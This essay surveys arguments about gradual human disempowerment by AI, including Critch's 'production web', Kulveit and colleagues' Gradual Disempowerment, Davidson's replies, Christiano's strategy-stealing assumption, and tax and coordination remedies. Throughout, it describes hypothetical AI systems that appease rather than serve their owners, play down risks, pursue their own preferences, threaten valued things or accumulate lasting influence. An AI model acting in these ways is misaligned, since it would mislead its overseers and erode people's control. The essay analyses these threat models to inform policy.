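*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario in which software first advises managers and then replaces them. Companies that don't use it fall behind. Mostly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another until they need nothing from anyone else, forming what Critch calls a production web. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that they do harm, and their own board members can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. Production eventually uses up or ruins the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

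Critch tells several versions of the story, all with the same ending. Software may replace engineers before managers, or banks may automate along with the companies instead of falling behind. Countries with strict rules may relax them when countries with loose rules boom. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person soon rejoins them. Similarly, correcting a single company would change little, because a rival would take over its role. Critch therefore wants people to reduce the competitive pressure, as well as build AI systems that strongly object to pushing people aside.

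Readers, including Christiano, objected that the AI systems in this story are simply misaligned with their owners. Shareholders need drinking water too, so an AI chief executive that did what they wanted would warn the board about the shortage and spend some of the profit on fixing it. A company can be extremely efficient and still use its profits to benefit people.

Critch replied that each board has already allowed its AI to act faster than the board can follow, because rival boards have done the same. They would all like to slow down together, but none can safely do it alone. This explains how owners could lose track of their companies better than it explains the ending, since boards that were running out of drinking water would have a strong reason to make a deal, and obedient AI systems could help them negotiate it.

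Critch also treats alignment as a matter of degree, so small shortfalls might accumulate. If each of 50 companies in a supply chain followed people's wishes 99% as well as the one before it, the last would follow them only about 60% as well. Customers at the end of the chain could correct some of the shortfall, but only in qualities they can check.

### The economy, culture and the state

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over several institutions at once. Jedlička (2026) summarises the mechanisms in *Why do we need social singularity?*. In the economy, AI replaces people first as workers and then as decision-makers. In culture, AI produces more and more of what people read and watch, and may exploit their weaknesses. The state becomes an efficient bureaucracy run by AI, with little room for citizens to take part. Governments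 also have less reason to represent citizens whose work they no longer need. Each loss makes the others harder to resist, because people with less income have less political influence, and people whose opinions AI shapes may find it harder to organise.

Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that people who lose their wages could still have other income. Some would own the companies and chips, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. As customers, people would still decide which films and news services succeeded. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies would have AI advisers to warn them of trouble, and these leaders would be few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson therefore expects power to pass mainly to a small group of people. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power, even though AI is well aligned, is about a tenth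 as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Most people would lose their influence whether it went to AI systems or to shareholders and officials. But the remedy would be different, because shareholders and officials can be taxed, sued or voted out under existing law.

Davidson also describes a version of the argument that he finds more convincing. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs of countries. Companies gain an advantage by using AI that pursues its own preferences some of the time. People who profit from this come to believe that it is harmless, and they buy AI that plays down the risks. People who object use less AI and fall behind. This scenario requires AI that is slightly misaligned but doesn't seek power. Davidson doubts that this would last, because people would set millions of superintelligent systems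 to work on alignment. If AI progress levelled off, they wouldn't have those systems, so a slight misalignment could last much longer.

Jedlička objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People who expect to lose their jobs or their say in politics may organise long before it happens, much as customers who expect a bank to fail rush to withdraw their money. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. The possibility of such resistance is a good reason to doubt that people would lose influence smoothly, although Jedlička doesn't estimate how strong it would be. People also sometimes organise in support of an AI system, as they did in the campaign to keep GPT-4o.

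Whether people lost influence would depend heavily on how capable AI was when progress levelled off. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, AI overtakes human experts in many fields. If AI levelled off while companies still needed people for a third of their work, those people could strike, and governments would still depend on their taxes.

### Could people copy whatever works?

People might lose little if they had AI as good as anyone's. This is the idea behind Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Whatever an AI with unwanted aims could do to gain lasting influence, a group of people with similar resources could do as well, and gain about as much. ("Stealing" a strategy just means copying it.)

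Suppose such an AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. Following an argument by Jessica Taylor, Christiano divides the people into 99 groups with 1% each. If each group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, each should end up with about as much as the AI, so the AI would still have about 1%.

Christiano meant this as an assumption to use in other arguments. Wei Dai, who earlier proposed that AI systems might merge, thought it made more sense as a goal to work towards, since it could fail in many ways:

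- Developers can check whether an AI makes money more easily than whether it helps people live well. AI systems, companies and alliances with simple goals may therefore be easier to build.
- People need food, clean air and safety, so they have more to protect in a conflict than software does.
- An AI could threaten to destroy things that people value. Copying the threat wouldn't help against a system that doesn't value them. (Taylor's argument covers contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and threats don't fit that pattern.)
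- People may not understand a rival's strategy well enough to copy it. Dai argued that an AI that goes along with its owner's mistakes will do worse, especially if other systems exploit those mistakes.
- People may give their resources away. Christiano was particularly worried that some would hand theirs to an AI with unwanted aims because it seemed sensible at the time.
- People spend much of what they have on the present. If the AI spends its whole 1% on future influence and people spend only a tenth of their 99%, the AI accounts for about 9% of that spending.

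A plateau would make the assumption more realistic in one respect, because more people could get AI nearly as good as the best, as long as chips weren't scarce. But it would not stop people from giving their resources away or neglecting the future.

### A slow shift in wealth

Spending on the present has a larger effect when it continues year after year. Suppose that AI systems run companies that hold a tenth of the world's wealth and reinvest everything they earn. All wealth earns 8% a year, but the owners of the other nine tenths spend 3% of theirs each year, so it grows by only 5%. The AI-run companies' share reaches 18% after 25 years, 31% after 50, and half after about 78 (ln 9 ÷ ln(1.08 ÷ 1.05)).

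Nobody has taken anything from anyone, and the other wealth has grown about 45-fold in the meantime, so its owners would hardly feel that they were losing. The result doesn't depend on any motive, as with firms that outlast their rivals by retaining earnings.

Taxes and spending can change the outcome. In these examples, the government spends the tax revenue instead of investing it:

| Change | Growth of automated wealth | Growth of other wealth | Time for the automated share to rise from a tenth to half |
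|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 5% | 78 years |
| Other owners spend 2% instead of 3% | 8% | 6% | 118 years |
| 50% tax on all investment income | 4% | 1% | 75 years |
| 25% tax on the automated companies' income only | 6% | 5% | 232 years |
| 37.5% tax on their income only | 5% | 5% | never |
| 50% tax on their income only | 4% | 5% | never; the share falls to 5% after 78 years |

A tax on everyone's investment income barely affects the shift, because it slows the growth of both kinds of wealth. A tax on profits that companies keep works much better. Owners could avoid it by withdrawing the money and spending it, but this would also slow the growth of the automated share. However, they could defeat the tax by moving the companies abroad.

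How much this shift reduces people's influence depends on who owns the automated companies. If pension funds own them, AI systems may manage half the world's wealth while people remain entitled to all of it. Davidson points out that competition doesn't require AI systems to own anything, since a person can let AI invest their money unsupervised and keep the returns. But owners who never withdraw money, read the accounts or replace the managers have given up most of their influence in practice. They could regain it only if they still understood the companies well enough to run them or choose someone else to run them.

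The shift can also stop by itself if some people save. Christiano suggests that short-term spending gives AI a one-time advantage rather than a growing one. Suppose a tenth of the non-automated wealth belongs to people who reinvest everything. Their wealth grows as fast as the automated companies', so the automated share levels off at about 53% instead of approaching 100%. But the savers end up with nearly all the rest, and everyone else's share shrinks towards zero. This is closer to Davidson's prediction than to a world in which all people lose influence.

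### Could coordination stop it?

If only one country taxed automated companies, it might lose them to its neighbours. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition has pushed in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The main historical example is the rise of farming, which nobody chose for humanity as a whole. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land, so there were more of them and they tended to win fights over land. Hunter-gatherers had to move, take up farming or die.

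Assadi considers three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong agreements between countries or other groups, and a large advantage for defence over attack, which would let communities ignore their rivals. If nothing else could prevent this future, its probability is at least the probability that all three are missing. Suppose there is an 80% chance of no world government, a 60% chance of no strong agreements if there is no world government, and a 70% chance of no large defensive advantage if the other two are missing. The probability of an evolutionary future is then at least about 34%, leaving aside the chance that humanity dies out or AI seizes power first. These numbers are only an illustration, since Assadi doesn't argue for any particular estimate.

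The assumption that nothing else could help is questionable. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which probably costs them money, and competition hasn't forced them to stop. Assadi also uses this example, but suspects that competition seems weak today because technology changes too fast for advantageous practices to spread. If technology stopped changing, the practices that won could remain dominant indefinitely. A plateau in AI could have a milder version of this effect. Companies that kept human approvals at a small extra cost might survive five years of competition but not fifty.

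Preventing this wouldn't always take a world government. A national law requiring a person to approve route closures would bind every airline in the country, so none would lose business to a domestic rival by obeying it. Groups can also make rules without a government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited their licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots, moved along by one each day, and monitored one another. Countries have also jointly limited the use of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer.

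Countries might find it easier to agree on a tax on compute than on a tax on automated companies' profits, because large data centres are hard to hide, while a company can shift its profits abroad with little visible trace.

Estep's more drastic recommendation is to help all the major AI systems merge into one coordinated global system. This would end competition between them, but customers would have no other supplier and inspectors would have no independent system to compare it with. A limited agreement about approvals or taxes is easier to correct if it proves mistaken.

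### Time to respond, and time to become dependent

A plateau would give governments and companies more time to make such rules. Legislators could study the same systems for years instead of writing rules for products that are obsolete before the rules take effect. Davidson thinks there is reason not to rush, because people will understand a gradual problem better once it has begun and can then respond more effectively than they could today.

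But people also become more dependent during those years. Suppose an airline has 100 employees who can rebook passengers without an AI agent. Each year 10% of them leave, and the airline doesn't replace them. It has 59 left after five years and 12 after twenty. If a law then requires airlines to be able to work without their AI agents, an airline with 59 of these employees can have them train more, but one with 12 would struggle and might lobby against the law instead.

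The shift in wealth is similar. After 25 years, the automated companies hold 18% of total wealth, and voters could probably still impose a tax on them. After 78 years they hold half, and governments may depend on them for electricity, deliveries and advice about tax. The same tax would then be much harder to pass, though no harder to calculate. A government that waited for clear evidence of harm could therefore wait too long, even if the AI systems hadn't improved at all.

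Some precautions are easy enough to take early. An airline could run without its agents for a day or two each year, so that staff kept their skills and managers learned which decisions staff could no longer make without the agents. A government could let permission to automate a public service expire after five years unless legislators renewed it. Even if they renewed it every time, they would first have to look at how the service was working.
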